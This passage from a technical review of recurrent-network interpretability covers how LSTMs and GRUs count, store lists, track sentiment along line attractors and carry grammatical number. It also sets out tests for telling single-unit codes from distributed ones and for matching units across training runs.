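Either u is 1 or p equals q. If p equals q, the first line makes u equal to −1, so "((" also gives zero, which is wrong. So u must be 1 and q must be −p. In an LSTM's counting unit, the forget gate corresponds to u. The trained linear networks came closer to these conditions as their training sequences grew longer but generally did not meet them. In one version of the task, accuracy on 50-symbol sequences rose from 69.0% after training on length 2 to 92.7% after training on length 8.

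Lan, Chemla and Katzir tried 3,360 training configurations for an LSTM the same size as their hand-built one, but training did not find the exact solution. The network with the best validation loss was trained on strings up to n = 21 and was correct up to n = 72. From n = 73, it accepted strings with one b too few.

The hand-built network, which counts exactly, and the trained network had almost the same prediction loss on the training data, 0.358. Training on this data barely favors exact counting, because the grammar that generates the strings produces one with n of 73 or more with a probability of about 0.7^73, or five in a trillion. Penalizing large weights discourages exact counting further, because it needs saturated gates, which require large weights. With a mild L2 penalty, the hand-built network's loss was 37,200, compared with 42 for the trained one.

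Lan and colleagues found that the preference reverses if the penalty is the number of bits needed to write down the weights, because 127 takes fewer bits than a long fraction. Gradient descent can't minimise this penalty directly. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) describes networks found by an evolutionary search that used this penalty, and they are provably correct on this language at any length. In a network trained in the ordinary way, one should expect an approximate counter and report the range over which it works.

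### Length in a translation model

Translation models usually produce output of about the right length, although they have no built-in mechanism for tracking length. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) looked for the units responsible. They began with the simpler task of copying strings of a's and b's, training a four-unit encoder-decoder LSTM on 2,500 strings of up to nine letters.

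The first unit's cell state fell by about 1 for each letter that the encoder read, reaching −6.99 for one string of seven letters. It rose by about 1 for each letter that the decoder wrote, and the decoder ended the string when the value reached zero. The other units held different quantities. The second, for example, held the number of b's minus the number of a's, plus 1 if the string ended in a.

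On new strings of up to 14 letters, the model sometimes confused an a with a b but never got the length wrong. Given 28 b's, however, it wrote 27. Shi and colleagues attribute this error to counting steps that are not exactly 1, the same drift as in Weiss's LSTM. The two kinds of error suggest that the model stores length separately from content.

They then trained an English-to-French model with two layers of 1,000 units on 12 million sentence pairs. At each of 143,379 words, they recorded the encoder's cell states and used a linear regression to predict how many words it had read. R² is the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for. The last column gives the typical error in words, on the assumption that the number of words read has a standard deviation of 8:

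| Second-layer units used | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 109 alone | 0.894 | 2.6 words |
| Units 109 and 334 | 0.936 | 2.0 words |
| Best seven found | 0.955 | 1.7 words |
| All 1,000 | 0.981 | 1.1 words |

No single unit tracks length as exactly as the copying model's first unit did. Good units often carry the same information, which limits the benefit of combining them. In the first layer, the ten units with the highest individual scores together reached an R² of 0.868, while ten units chosen as a set reached 0.969.

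During decoding, units 109 and 334 behaved similarly on the sentence that Shi and colleagues plotted. The paper describes them as contributing gradually to the decision to stop, rather than acting as a simple switch. The probability of ending the sentence rose much more abruptly, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ to 0.998.

All of these results are correlations. Shi and colleagues did not ablate unit 109 or change its value, so we don't know whether translations would become too long or too short without it. An R² of 0.894 is also weak evidence of counting. A unit that follows 1 − 0.9^t over 20 steps has an R² of 0.93 with the step number, even though its last increase is less than a seventh the size of its first and it would soon level off.

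### Telling a counter from similar signals

In Shi's encoder, the number of words read, the position in the sentence and the time elapsed are always the same number, so no analysis of those recordings could separate them. The line-length cell has a similar problem with characters and words. The remedy is to construct sequences in which the candidates come apart. For brackets, one short sequence separates four of them:

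| Signal | ( | [ | ( | ) | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open round brackets | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Round brackets opened so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nesting depth, both types | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steps elapsed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

With only one type of bracket, the first and third rows would be identical, and all four rows would be identical during an unbroken run of opening brackets. The network must be trained on the additional symbols, because its response to an unfamiliar symbol would be unpredictable. In some of their transformer experiments in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained on sequences that included "void" symbols, which the model had to ignore. The same training data would work for an LSTM or GRU.

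In the translation model, one could compare English sentences of equal length whose French translations differ in length. If unit 109 reaches the same value for all of them, it tracks the number of words read. If its value varies with the French length, it is closer to a prediction of how many words are left to write.

It is also better to analyse a unit's changes than its level, since any two signals that rise steadily will correlate. For an LSTM reading brackets, one can fit:

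```
c_t − c_(t−1) = α·(opening) + β·(closing) + γ·(other symbol) + δ·c_(t−1)
```

Each bracketed term is 1 for that kind of symbol and 0 otherwise. A counter should have α = −β, with γ and δ at zero. A unit that tracks elapsed time has the same value for α, β and γ. The levelling-off signal 1 − 0.9^t has a δ of −0.1, which distinguishes it from a counter despite its high R². In an LSTM, δ should equal f − 1 if the forget gate is steady, so the recorded gate values can be used to check the fit. The fit also predicts how the count will fail, because α + β is the drift per pair and δ is the leak.

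High accuracy on the task doesn't show that the network counts unless the wrong answers are close to the right ones. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained LSTMs on n a's, n b's and n c's with three kinds of incorrect string. They also trained versions in which the recurrent weights stayed at their random starting values and only the final classifier learned. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs on strings of 41 to 500 symbols:

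| Incorrect strings | Whole LSTM trained | Only the classifier trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| A limited number of edits from a correct string | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| Near misses, such as one a too few and one b too many | 74.4% | 74.5% |

When the incorrect strings are random, even a random LSTM that has learned nothing about counting scores 93%, probably because most such strings have their letters in the wrong order. When they are near misses, the trained LSTM was on average no better than the random one, though its best run reached 87.5%. Dave and colleagues attribute the failures to counts that collapse in the cell state and to the saturation of h, which keeps the classifier from detecting the remaining differences.

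The strongest test is to change the stored count and see how the network's predictions change. If a unit stores the number of unmatched a's, adding 3 to its cell state after the last a should make the network predict exactly three more b's, and subtracting 2 should make it predict two fewer. A unit that tracks elapsed time, or one that only correlates with the count, would not produce this pattern over a range of shifts.

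Grant, Goodman and McClelland ran a version of this test on a 20-unit LSTM that had to produce as many response symbols as it had seen items. The values of units 12 and 18 correlated visibly with the count. But when the researchers replaced both values with those from another sequence, the network produced the corresponding number of symbols in only 39.9% of cases, and the errors had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. Other units may also have affected the count, or the old count may have returned from the cell states, since the paper describes the copied values as entries of the hidden state h.

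## When the information is spread over many units

Suppose that units A and B both have the value 0.7 after a singular subject and −0.7 after a plural one, and that the sign of A + B determines the verb. The sum is 1.4 or −1.4. If a researcher sets A to zero, the sum is still 0.7 or −0.7, so the verb is still right. The same is true for B. A scan that ablates one unit at a time and counts wrong verbs therefore finds nothing, although the two units together determine the verb. Patching A alone from a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number only brings the sum to zero.

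A graded score would identify both units, because removing either one halves the sum. But if 100 units carried 0.014 each, removing one would reduce the sum by only 1%.

If we plot A against B, the two states lie on the diagonal, each about 1 from the origin. The position along the diagonal is a single number, about +1 or −1, that stores the state just as a single unit would.

### Directions, subspaces and superposition

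A direction is a weighted sum of units, here 0.71·A + 0.71·B, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Several directions span a subspace. A single unit is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Individual units can look confusing even when the code is simple, because each property may be stored along a direction that spans several units. Let s be +1 or −1 for the subject's number and t be +1 or −1 for some unrelated property, and suppose two units have activations A = 0.7(s + t) and B = 0.7(s − t). Unit A is zero when s and t have opposite signs and otherwise reflects both properties. But A + B = 1.4s and A − B = 1.4t, so the two properties can be read separately without interference, even though each unit responds to both.

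Superposition is a separate case in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. In the smallest example, one unit goes to +1 for one feature and −1 for another. A later layer can read the first feature from the positive part of the unit's value and the second from the negative part, and the two are confused only when both are present. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a decoder that reads the two parts separately recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. Rotation and superposition can both produce units that respond to several things, but according to the survey, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

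Recurrent networks also have to keep apart inputs that arrived at different times. *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that reproduce each input after a fixed delay. With linear recurrence, every step multiplies the state by the same matrix W, so an input that arrived s steps ago lies along the direction W^s·w, where w is its direction on arrival. A delay of three steps requires four directions for a single input signal, one for each age from 0 to 3, but a two-unit network has only two dimensions.

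When a network spreads information over many units, a stored input can leak into the output at the wrong time, or two stored inputs can add up to something that resembles a third. The equations behind this analysis contain no gates, but the consequence for finding units with specific roles applies to any recurrent network. A unit's response to an item may shrink or change sign as the item ages, so averaging over all ages can hide the response.

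### Why gates give single units a special status

In a plain linear layer, no unit is special, because you can rotate the layer's values by any angle, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and get the same output. The Sokoban network, for example, starts with two convolutional layers that have no nonlinearity. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) multiplied these layers' weights with the gate weights to get one filter from the image to a gate, and interpreted that filter rather than each layer's weights separately.

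A gate breaks this symmetry because it multiplies each unit by its own number. Suppose the network has to keep s and clear t in the example above, using forget gates f_A and f_B:

```
A + B  becomes  0.7·s·(f_A + f_B) + 0.7·t·(f_A − f_B)
A − B  becomes  0.7·t·(f_A + f_B) + 0.7·s·(f_A − f_B)
```

Whatever the gates do, s and t keep the same share of their strength, and unequal gates mix them. If each property had its own unit, gates of 1 and 0 would be enough. A network that has to store, clear or release items at different times therefore has a reason to put them in different units. (It could also cancel t by writing its opposite through the candidate, but then it has to know what t is.)

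This argument supports specific roles for groups of units more than for single units. If the gates of 50 units always open and close together, they multiply all 50 values by the same number, so a direction within the group does not change. The tanh still acts on each unit separately, but it is nearly linear for small values. We should therefore expect separate groups for items with different timing, and much less specialization among the units within each group.

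### A running total along a line

Ari Morcos and colleagues argued in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) that units whose behaviour is easy to interpret, such as those that prefer one class, are no more important to a network's performance than other units. This claim is about units in general, and individual selective units can still be important, as units 776 and 988 in the English LSTM are. A unit can also be important without being selective, since one that opens other units' gates may have no preference for any class.

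That result was one reason Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues studied the whole state at once in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). They trained LSTMs, GRUs and two simpler recurrent networks to label reviews as positive or negative. When they plotted every unit of an LSTM over the first 150 words of a review, the traces looked impossible to interpret. Yet two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state. Before training, the variation was spread over many more directions.

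They analysed the network in three steps.

1. Find the fixed points, which are states that the network leaves unchanged when the input is zero. Writing one step of the network as F, a fixed point h* satisfies h* = F(h*, 0). The search starts from states that occur in real reviews and adjusts them to minimise the squared difference between h and F(h, 0).
2. Linearise around each fixed point. Close to h*, a small deviation Δh changes almost linearly, so that Δh_t ≈ J·Δh_(t−1) + K·x_t. Here J contains the slopes of F with respect to the old state and K those with respect to the input.
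3. Split J into modes. Each mode is a direction along which one step multiplies a deviation by a constant λ. An input's effect shrinks to about 37% after 1/|ln|λ|| steps, so a λ of 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps and 0.999 to 1,000.

For an LSTM, the state in these steps has to include c as well as h, because the next step depends on both.

A toy network shows what this analysis can find. Let each of two units take the average of both units' old values at every step, and let the word "good" add 0.2 to A only:

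| Word | good | the | film | good | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A + B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Any state with A = B is a fixed point, so the fixed points form a line. Along this line λ is 1, so a stored value never decays. A difference between A and B disappears in one step, because λ is 0 across the line. Unit A jumps at each "good" and then partly falls back, and B follows one step later. Only their sum is a clean running total. Neither unit could store anything alone, because A loses half its value at every step if B stays at zero.

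The trained networks behave much like this. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture, which lie close to a curve that runs in the direction the output layer reads. Such a curve is called a line attractor, a term unrelated to the attractor nouns in agreement tests. Positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions along the curve, and neutral words barely move it. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, which average about 175 words, the slowest mode lasts on the order of 1,000 words and the next two about 100. At those rates, 84% of the first word's effect survives to the end of an average review in the slowest mode, and 17% in the next two.

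If a state moves along a line, each unit's value is roughly a constant plus its weight times the position on the line. Over time, the value follows a scaled copy of the running total, plus short-lived responses to individual words. When the weight is large, the unit looks like the sentiment neuron. In a layer of 256 units with equal weights, each unit moves by only a sixteenth of the distance along the line, and the short-lived responses can easily hide the trend. A line attractor and a single storing unit are compatible, since the line could run along one unit's axis.

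Ablation results also depend on how the units maintain the line. If 100 units hold the total by averaging, as in the toy network, removing one lowers λ from 1 to 0.99. An early word's effect then fades to 17% of its original size over 175 words. In an ablation scan, every unit would therefore matter about equally for long reviews.

The linear description is accurate for one step, with a typical error of around 10%, but the errors build up over a whole review. It also amounts to counting positive and negative words, which a model that ignores word order can do. Such a model scored 88.5% on the IMDB film reviews, better than the LSTM's 86.9%, but on Yelp the LSTM scored higher, with 95.1% against 93.4%.

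### What the largest directions miss

Word order accounts for that Yelp advantage. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020), shuffling the words of Yelp reviews lowered a GRU's accuracy by about 4 points. After "not" or "extremely", the network's state moves off the line, then drifts back over the next 5 to 10 words. Until it returns, new words have a different effect on the prediction, which is how the network handles a phrase such as "not bad".

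Two directions at right angles to the line captured 96% of the variation in these shifts. The shifts don't show up in the two directions with the most variation overall. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the directions that capture them by looking for the words that most changed the network's sensitivity to the next word. To test such a modifier subspace, they trained networks on a small artificial language with invented versions of "not" and "extremely". When they cancelled the part of the next word's effect that lay in the subspace, the modifier no longer had any influence. Ranking directions by variance can therefore miss important ones, just as ranking units by activity can miss important units.

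Other tasks don't always produce a line. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) trained recurrent networks to sort user requests into seven classes. Earlier work on text classification suggested that the states would fill six dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes, but the actual number depended on the size of the layers. The networks had a few stable fixed points rather than a continuous surface of them, along with saddle points, which draw the state in from most directions and push it out along others.

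### Lists stored by position or by scale

A network can track sentiment with a single running total, but to repeat a list it has to keep every item separate. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* shows that GRUs do this in different ways depending on their size. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs on lists of one to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. The smallest networks, with 48 units, repeated 95% of lists without error, and those with 128 or more units repeated essentially all of them.

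Their first hypothesis was that each position in the list has its own subspace. To test it, they trained an intervention while keeping the GRU's weights fixed. A learned rotation matrix R re-expresses the state in new coordinates, and a learned assignment gives each coordinate to at most one position. The intervention for position k then copies that position's coordinates from one run into another:

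```
h_new = Rᵀ·[ a_k ⊙ (R·h_source) + (1 − a_k) ⊙ (R·h_target) ]
```

Here a_k is 1 for the coordinates that belong to position k and 0 for the rest, and Rᵀ turns the result back into unit values. If the target list is "x d y c" and the source list is "b q a r", replacing positions 1 and 3 of the target with those of the source should make the GRU write "b d a c". This is activation patching applied to directions instead of units. Training adjusts R and the assignment of coordinates to positions until the replacements produce the right lists, and the score is measured on new lists.

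The second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring symbols. That would suit a decoder that receives its own last output, because it could look up the pair that starts with that symbol. The table shows how often each intervention worked, in percent:

| Intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
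| Subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Change of scale | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The last row tests a third idea, which came from looking at the gates of the small networks. This is the shared code mentioned earlier, in which a symbol's size encodes its position. To replace a symbol at position j, the intervention adds the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, scaled for that position:

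```
h_new = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old)
s_j = g·γ^j + β·j + b
```

The symbol vectors e and the scaling terms g, γ, β and b are all learned, and each unit has its own scaling. The γ^j term matters most. With γ and β fixed at 1, the success rate was only 21%.

Csordás and colleagues built a small model to show how such a code can work. Let each symbol be 0.4 times as large as the one before. The list "b a b" becomes 1·b + 0.4·a + 0.16·b, or 1.16·b + 0.4·a. The largest part is b, so the decoder writes b and subtracts 1·b. That leaves 0.4·a + 0.16·b, so it writes a, subtracts 0.4·a, and finishes with b. The current symbol is always the largest part because all later symbols together add up to less than it does. They call this an onion representation, since the decoder peels off one layer to reach the next.

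Ordinary probes miss almost all of this information. In the 64-unit GRUs, a linear probe that had to decode the whole list at once succeeded 1% of the time, and a nonlinear one 4%. A probe that removed one symbol at a time reached 97%. Someone relying on the linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the GRUs didn't store the list.

The gates explain both solutions. In the 1,024-unit network, a unit's update gate closes sharply to new input at a particular position, which freezes the unit's value. Different units freeze at different positions, so each position gets its own group of units. This is expected if gates cause items with different timing to be stored in different units. The learned rotation may even be unnecessary in this network, and swapping only the units that froze at position k would test that. In the 64-unit network, all the update gates close gradually and at the same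 time, so each new symbol is added to the same units at a smaller scale than the last.

The network's size matters because 30 symbols in nine positions would require 270 separate directions, far more than 64 units can keep at right angles, while scaling needs only 30. The decoder's feedback also matters. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit GRUs that didn't receive their own outputs as input, the networks could not peel off layers, and swapping pair subspaces worked 95% of the time.

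That result is also a control, because it shows that the search for subspaces can succeed in a network with 64 units. The control is weaker for 48 units, where the same swap worked only 18% of the time and the networks without feedback did not learn the task well. The scaling intervention can't identify a code by itself, because it also worked 94% of the time in the largest networks, which have separate subspaces. It probably worked there because a different decay rate for each unit can imitate gates that close at different times. The case for the onion code in small networks therefore depends on both the success of the scaling intervention there and the failure of the linear swaps.

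### Sparse autoencoders on recurrent states

Sparse autoencoders search for many directions at once, without labels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* applied them to the hidden state of that network, an LSTM. Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel. The autoencoder features that predict the agent's next move had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) 5.9% lower on average than those of the best channels. Linear probes on all channels did about as well as single channels.

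Unlike LSTMs and GRUs, newer recurrent language models such as Gated DeltaNet, which Young (2026) studied in *WriteSAE*, have a matrix as their state. Each word adds to it a matrix that is the product of two vectors. The forget gate multiplies the whole state by a single number, so the update doesn't treat any entry specially, and there is less reason to expect readable units. Young trained an autoencoder whose features have the same shape as these additions. To test it, Young replaced one addition with the best-matching feature and compared the model's next-word probabilities with those of the intact model.

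The feature did less damage than deleting the addition at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, but the damage could still be large. In two of the three layers tested, the median change in the probabilities was over 70% as large as after deletion, and in the third it was 37%. When Young trained the autoencoder again from other random starting points, fewer than 1% of the features had a close match. The features may be useful building blocks, but there's little reason to treat each one as a part of the model the way a unit is.

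### Deciding which kind of code a network uses

The following tests go from the simplest code to the most complicated. All of them need held-out sequences.

1. Compare the best unit with the best direction. A good starting direction is the difference between the average states for the two labels, because a probe's weights also include units that merely cancel noise. With the weights d_j scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the quantity 1/Σd_j⁴ estimates how many units share the direction. It is 1 for a single unit, 2 for the pair at the start of this section, and 650 for an even spread over 650 units.
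2. Ablate growing groups of units, in order of their weight in that direction. This would reveal units that cover for each other, as the short-range number units do. Then leave the units alone and replace only the state's value *along the direction* with its average. If this breaks the behaviour when no single unit does, the direction is the better description.
3. Rotate the recorded states at random, repeat the single-unit search on the new coordinates, and do this perhaps 100 times. If one of 650 units carries the whole signal, a random rotation leaves even the best coordinate with only about 0.13 of it. If the original units score no better than the rotated ones, they have no special status for this property.
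4. Train a subspace swap like the one for lists. A rotation of 1,024 units has about 524,000 adjustable values, so the same training should also be run on a GRU with random weights, where it ought to fail.
5. If the swap fails, check that it can succeed in another network of the same size. Only then does the failure point to a nonlinear code. The gate patterns may suggest what the code is, and an intervention built on that guess needs a control with its key term switched off.

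| Test | One or a few units | Subspace | Nonlinear code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best unit and best direction | About equal | Direction clearly better | Both may be poor |
| Ablating growing groups | Sharp drop at the start | Gradual decline | Gradual decline |
| Random rotation | Best score falls | Little change | Little change |
| Subspace swap | Works, and involves few units | Works | Fails |

The third column applies when a subspace is not aligned with the individual units. The 1,024-unit GRU is an intermediate case, because each position has its own group of units but the symbol is probably a pattern across the group. A random rotation would mix the groups for different positions but hardly change how well any one coordinate identifies a symbol. The tests should therefore be run separately for each property, such as position or symbol.

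## Repeating the search in other training runs

Most of what Lakretz and colleagues reported about units 776 and 988 comes from one trained network. Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same text produces a different network. A role found in only one run could be an accident of that run.

### Why unit numbers don't carry over

If we swap all the weights into and out of unit 776 with those of unit 900 in the same layer, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the plural unit is now number 900. A layer of 650 units has about 10^1548 such orderings, and training is equally likely to produce any of them, so looking up unit 776 in a second network is no more informative than looking up any other unit in the layer.

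The sign of a unit's value is arbitrary too. If you reverse the sign of every weight and bias that feeds an LSTM unit's candidate, then reverse the sign of every weight that multiplies the unit's hidden state, its c and h change sign, but its gates, all the other units and the output stay the same. A unit that is negative after plural subjects in one run may therefore be positive in another, while its gates open and shut in the same order.

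The following properties can be compared across runs:

- how many units the behaviour depends on, and in which layer they are
- when their gates open and shut
- whether their outgoing weights separate the relevant outputs, such as singular and plural verbs
- which errors the network makes, with and without the units

Two training runs can also produce networks that solve the same task with different codes, as happened with GRUs of different sizes that stored lists. In that case, no reordering of the units will make the two networks match.

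### Matching units by correlation

To find a unit's counterpart in a second network:

1. Run the same sequences through both networks and record every unit at every step.
2. Subtract each unit's average at each aligned step, so that units don't match merely because both change with position. Skip this for counting units.
3. Correlate every unit in one network with every unit in the other, ignoring the sign. Two layers of 650 units give 422,500 correlations.
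4. Keep the pairs in which each unit is the other's best match.
5. Rotate the second network's states at random and repeat the search. A real match should have a higher correlation than the best rotated coordinate.
6. Ablate the matched unit in the second network and check that the same kinds of sentence fail.

Step 4 misses a role that one unit performs in one run and two units share in another. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) therefore combines one-to-one matching with methods that match one unit to several, or one group to another.

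In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) used correlations between runs to find important units without labels. They expected separately trained models to learn the same useful properties, so a unit with close counterparts in other models should matter more than one without. They trained 18 LSTM encoder-decoders with two layers of 500 units on United Nations documents. Three models translated English into each of five languages, and three reproduced the English. The three models for each language were trained on different sets of 500,000 sentences.

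Two of their rankings use the correlation ρ between single units:

```
MaxCorr(i) = highest |ρ| between unit i and any unit in any other model
MinCorr(i) = lowest value, across the other models, of
             unit i's highest |ρ| within that model
```

Suppose unit A's best matches in two other models have correlations of 0.9 and 0.2, and unit B's have 0.7 and 0.6. MaxCorr uses the highest correlation and ranks A first, while MinCorr uses the lowest and ranks B first. MinCorr is the better score for supporting a claim that a role recurs in every run. Bau and colleagues also ranked units by how well a regression on all of another model's units could predict them, which allows for information that is concentrated in one unit in one run but spread across many in another.

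In an English-Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 units in any of these rankings lowered the translation score, BLEU, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. Shared units therefore matter more than unshared ones, but zeroing random units as well would have shown how much more they matter than typical units. The test also zeroed units only after the encoder had finished, so it measures how much the decoder depends on them, but not how much the rest of the encoder does.

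High-ranking units often had mundane roles. In that model, position in the sentence explained at least 63% of the variation in eight of the top ten MinCorr units. Step 2 of the procedure is meant to keep such units from displacing the ones that interest us.

The most useful result for our purpose concerns brackets. In each translation model, Bau and colleagues looked for the unit that best predicted whether a word was inside parentheses, quotation marks or square brackets:

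| Model | Best unit | Its F1 score | F1 of the second-best unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-Spanish, run 1 | 232 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| English-Spanish, run 2 | 208 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| English-Spanish, run 3 | 47 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| English-French, run 3 | 253 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

In 13 of the 15 translation models, one unit scored at least 0.54 and no other unit scored above 0.44. The French model in the last row and one Arabic model had no such unit. A researcher who examined only one of those two would have concluded that LSTM translators don't develop a bracket unit.

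A unit can also lack a counterpart because the other model was trained on a different task. One unit in an English-Arabic model tracked verb tense. Its best match had a correlation of 0.66 in another Arabic model and −0.69 in a French one, but only −0.33 in the models that reproduced English. Copying a sentence may not require the encoder to identify its tense.

Most units may have no close counterpart in another training run. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that just 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs. Such neurons seem to matter, since *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating them significantly increases the loss.

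### Twenty Italian networks

Lakretz and colleagues compared runs by function instead of by correlation. In addition to Gulordava's Italian LSTM, they trained 19 more on the same 80 million words of Wikipedia, with the same settings but different random starting weights. In each network, they zeroed groups of up to ten units, drawn from those that ranked highest when units were ablated one at a time.

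Removing unit 776 had brought the English network down to chance, but no single ablation did this to any of the Italian networks. The most important unit in Gulordava's Italian model was unit 815, and removing it lowered accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun from 94% to 75%. Zeroing three or fewer units was enough to reach chance on these sentences in all 20 networks, and the average was two. If this were true of fewer than 86% of all such training runs, it would be true of all 20 in a sample less than 5% of the time.

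The gate pattern recurred almost as reliably, in 19 of the 20 networks. In each of the 19, a unit opened and shut its gates like the English number units and held the subject's number past the other noun. In seven of them, one unit stored both singular and plural, with opposite signs. Lakretz and colleagues call such a unit bi-polar. In the other 12, the unit was uni-polar, like the two English units.

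The input gates reveal this difference, because a bi-polar unit's gate opens at every subject and a uni-polar plural unit's gate opens only at plural ones. Correlations on template sentences would not reveal it, because if a bi-polar unit takes the values −1 and +1 for singular and plural, and a uni-polar unit takes 0 and 1, they correlate perfectly.

### A default to singular

When Lakretz and colleagues removed more than a few units, accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun kept falling, to about 10% on average. A network that had lost the subject's number and had no preference for either verb form would score about 50%. They conclude that the networks choose the singular verb by default, and that the long-range units mainly store the exception, a plural subject.

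The damaged networks could also have been following the latest noun, which is singular in these sentences. The two explanations make different predictions for other combinations:

| Subject, second noun | Default to singular | Following the latest noun |
|---|---|---|
| Plural, singular | Wrong | Wrong |
| Singular, plural | Right | Wrong |
| Plural, plural | Wrong | Right |

For singular subjects followed by a plural noun, accuracy was higher in all 20 networks, which suggests a default. The last row would be a useful further test because a default alone should cause errors there, even though both nouns are plural.

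Part of the effect may come from zeroing, because zero is roughly the value a uni-polar plural unit takes for "singular". For a bi-polar unit, zero is closer to neutral. Accuracy fell below chance in all 20 networks, including those with bi-polar units, so this probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Replacing each unit's activation with its mean would show how much of the default remains.

The English network has a similar default, but it is harder to see. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, split every hidden and cell state into a part that came from a chosen source and a remainder, then compared the verb forms using only the chosen part. One source was the subject. Another was the set of constant terms in the gates and candidates, the b's in the LSTM equations. Accuracy in percent was:

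| Subject, second noun | Whole network | Subject's part | Constant terms' part | Subject's part, without constant terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |

The constant terms favour the singular verb almost regardless of the sentence, while the model needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural verb. The exact figures depend on how the method divides up the gates' nonlinear functions. An earlier version of the calculation gave 14.3% instead of 60.5%, but supported the same conclusion.

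The English network's default to singular can't simply reflect which verb form is most common, because the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as frequent in the training text. The constant terms of the output layer favour plural verbs because of this frequency. The network therefore has two opposing biases, and when intact it makes more errors on singular subjects. It also needs unit 988 to store singular number, even though singular is its default.

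The intact Italian networks made more errors on plural subjects than on singular ones. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, suggest that models make more errors on whichever number has the grammatically marked verb form. That is the singular in English ("greets") and the plural in Italian. This explanation is still a guess because it is based on only two languages.

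### A prediction about nested sentences

If only two or three units can carry a noun's grammatical number past another noun, the network should have trouble carrying two numbers at once. In "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", "loves" must agree with "girl" and "avoids" with "son". When the network reaches "girl", its long-range units already hold the number of "son". The short-range units can store the number of "girl", but they will lose it at "fathers". The network should therefore fail on the inner verb, "loves", and succeed on the outer verb, "avoids", even though "avoids" is further from its subject.

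Lakretz and colleagues tested this on the Italian model with 4,096 sentences of each of four types. The table shows results for the second subject's verb when the two subjects differed in number:

| Sentence type | English translation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | Success | Almost no errors |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Success | Almost no errors |
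| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | None | Many errors, but better than chance |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Failure | Worse than chance |

The network did better than chance on the outer verb of the nested sentences. The traces of unit 815 were also consistent with this. In successive sentences, the unit's value returned to about zero after the first verb, and then it stored the second subject's number. In nested sentences, it held the outer subject's number throughout.

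This is a good test of the mechanism because the researchers had found the units using sentences with a single subject and verb. The prediction is also unusual, because a network that had trouble only with long distances would do worse on the outer verb.

The errors alone are weaker evidence. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested Gulordava's English LSTM and four sizes of the transformer GPT-2 on English versions of the sentences. All five models fell below chance on the inner verb when a singular inner subject came between a plural outer subject and a plural attractor, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". Transformers have no LSTM cells that could store the outer subject's number, so something else must cause their errors. The plural attractor also favours the wrong verb in these sentences. Sentences with a plural outer subject, a singular inner subject and a singular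 attractor separate the causes better, because a stored number from the outer subject would produce a plural inner verb, while agreement with the latest noun or a default to singular would not.

One could test the bottleneck directly by overwriting the long-range units with the inner subject's grammatical number just after that subject appears. The network should then get the inner verb right and the outer verb wrong.

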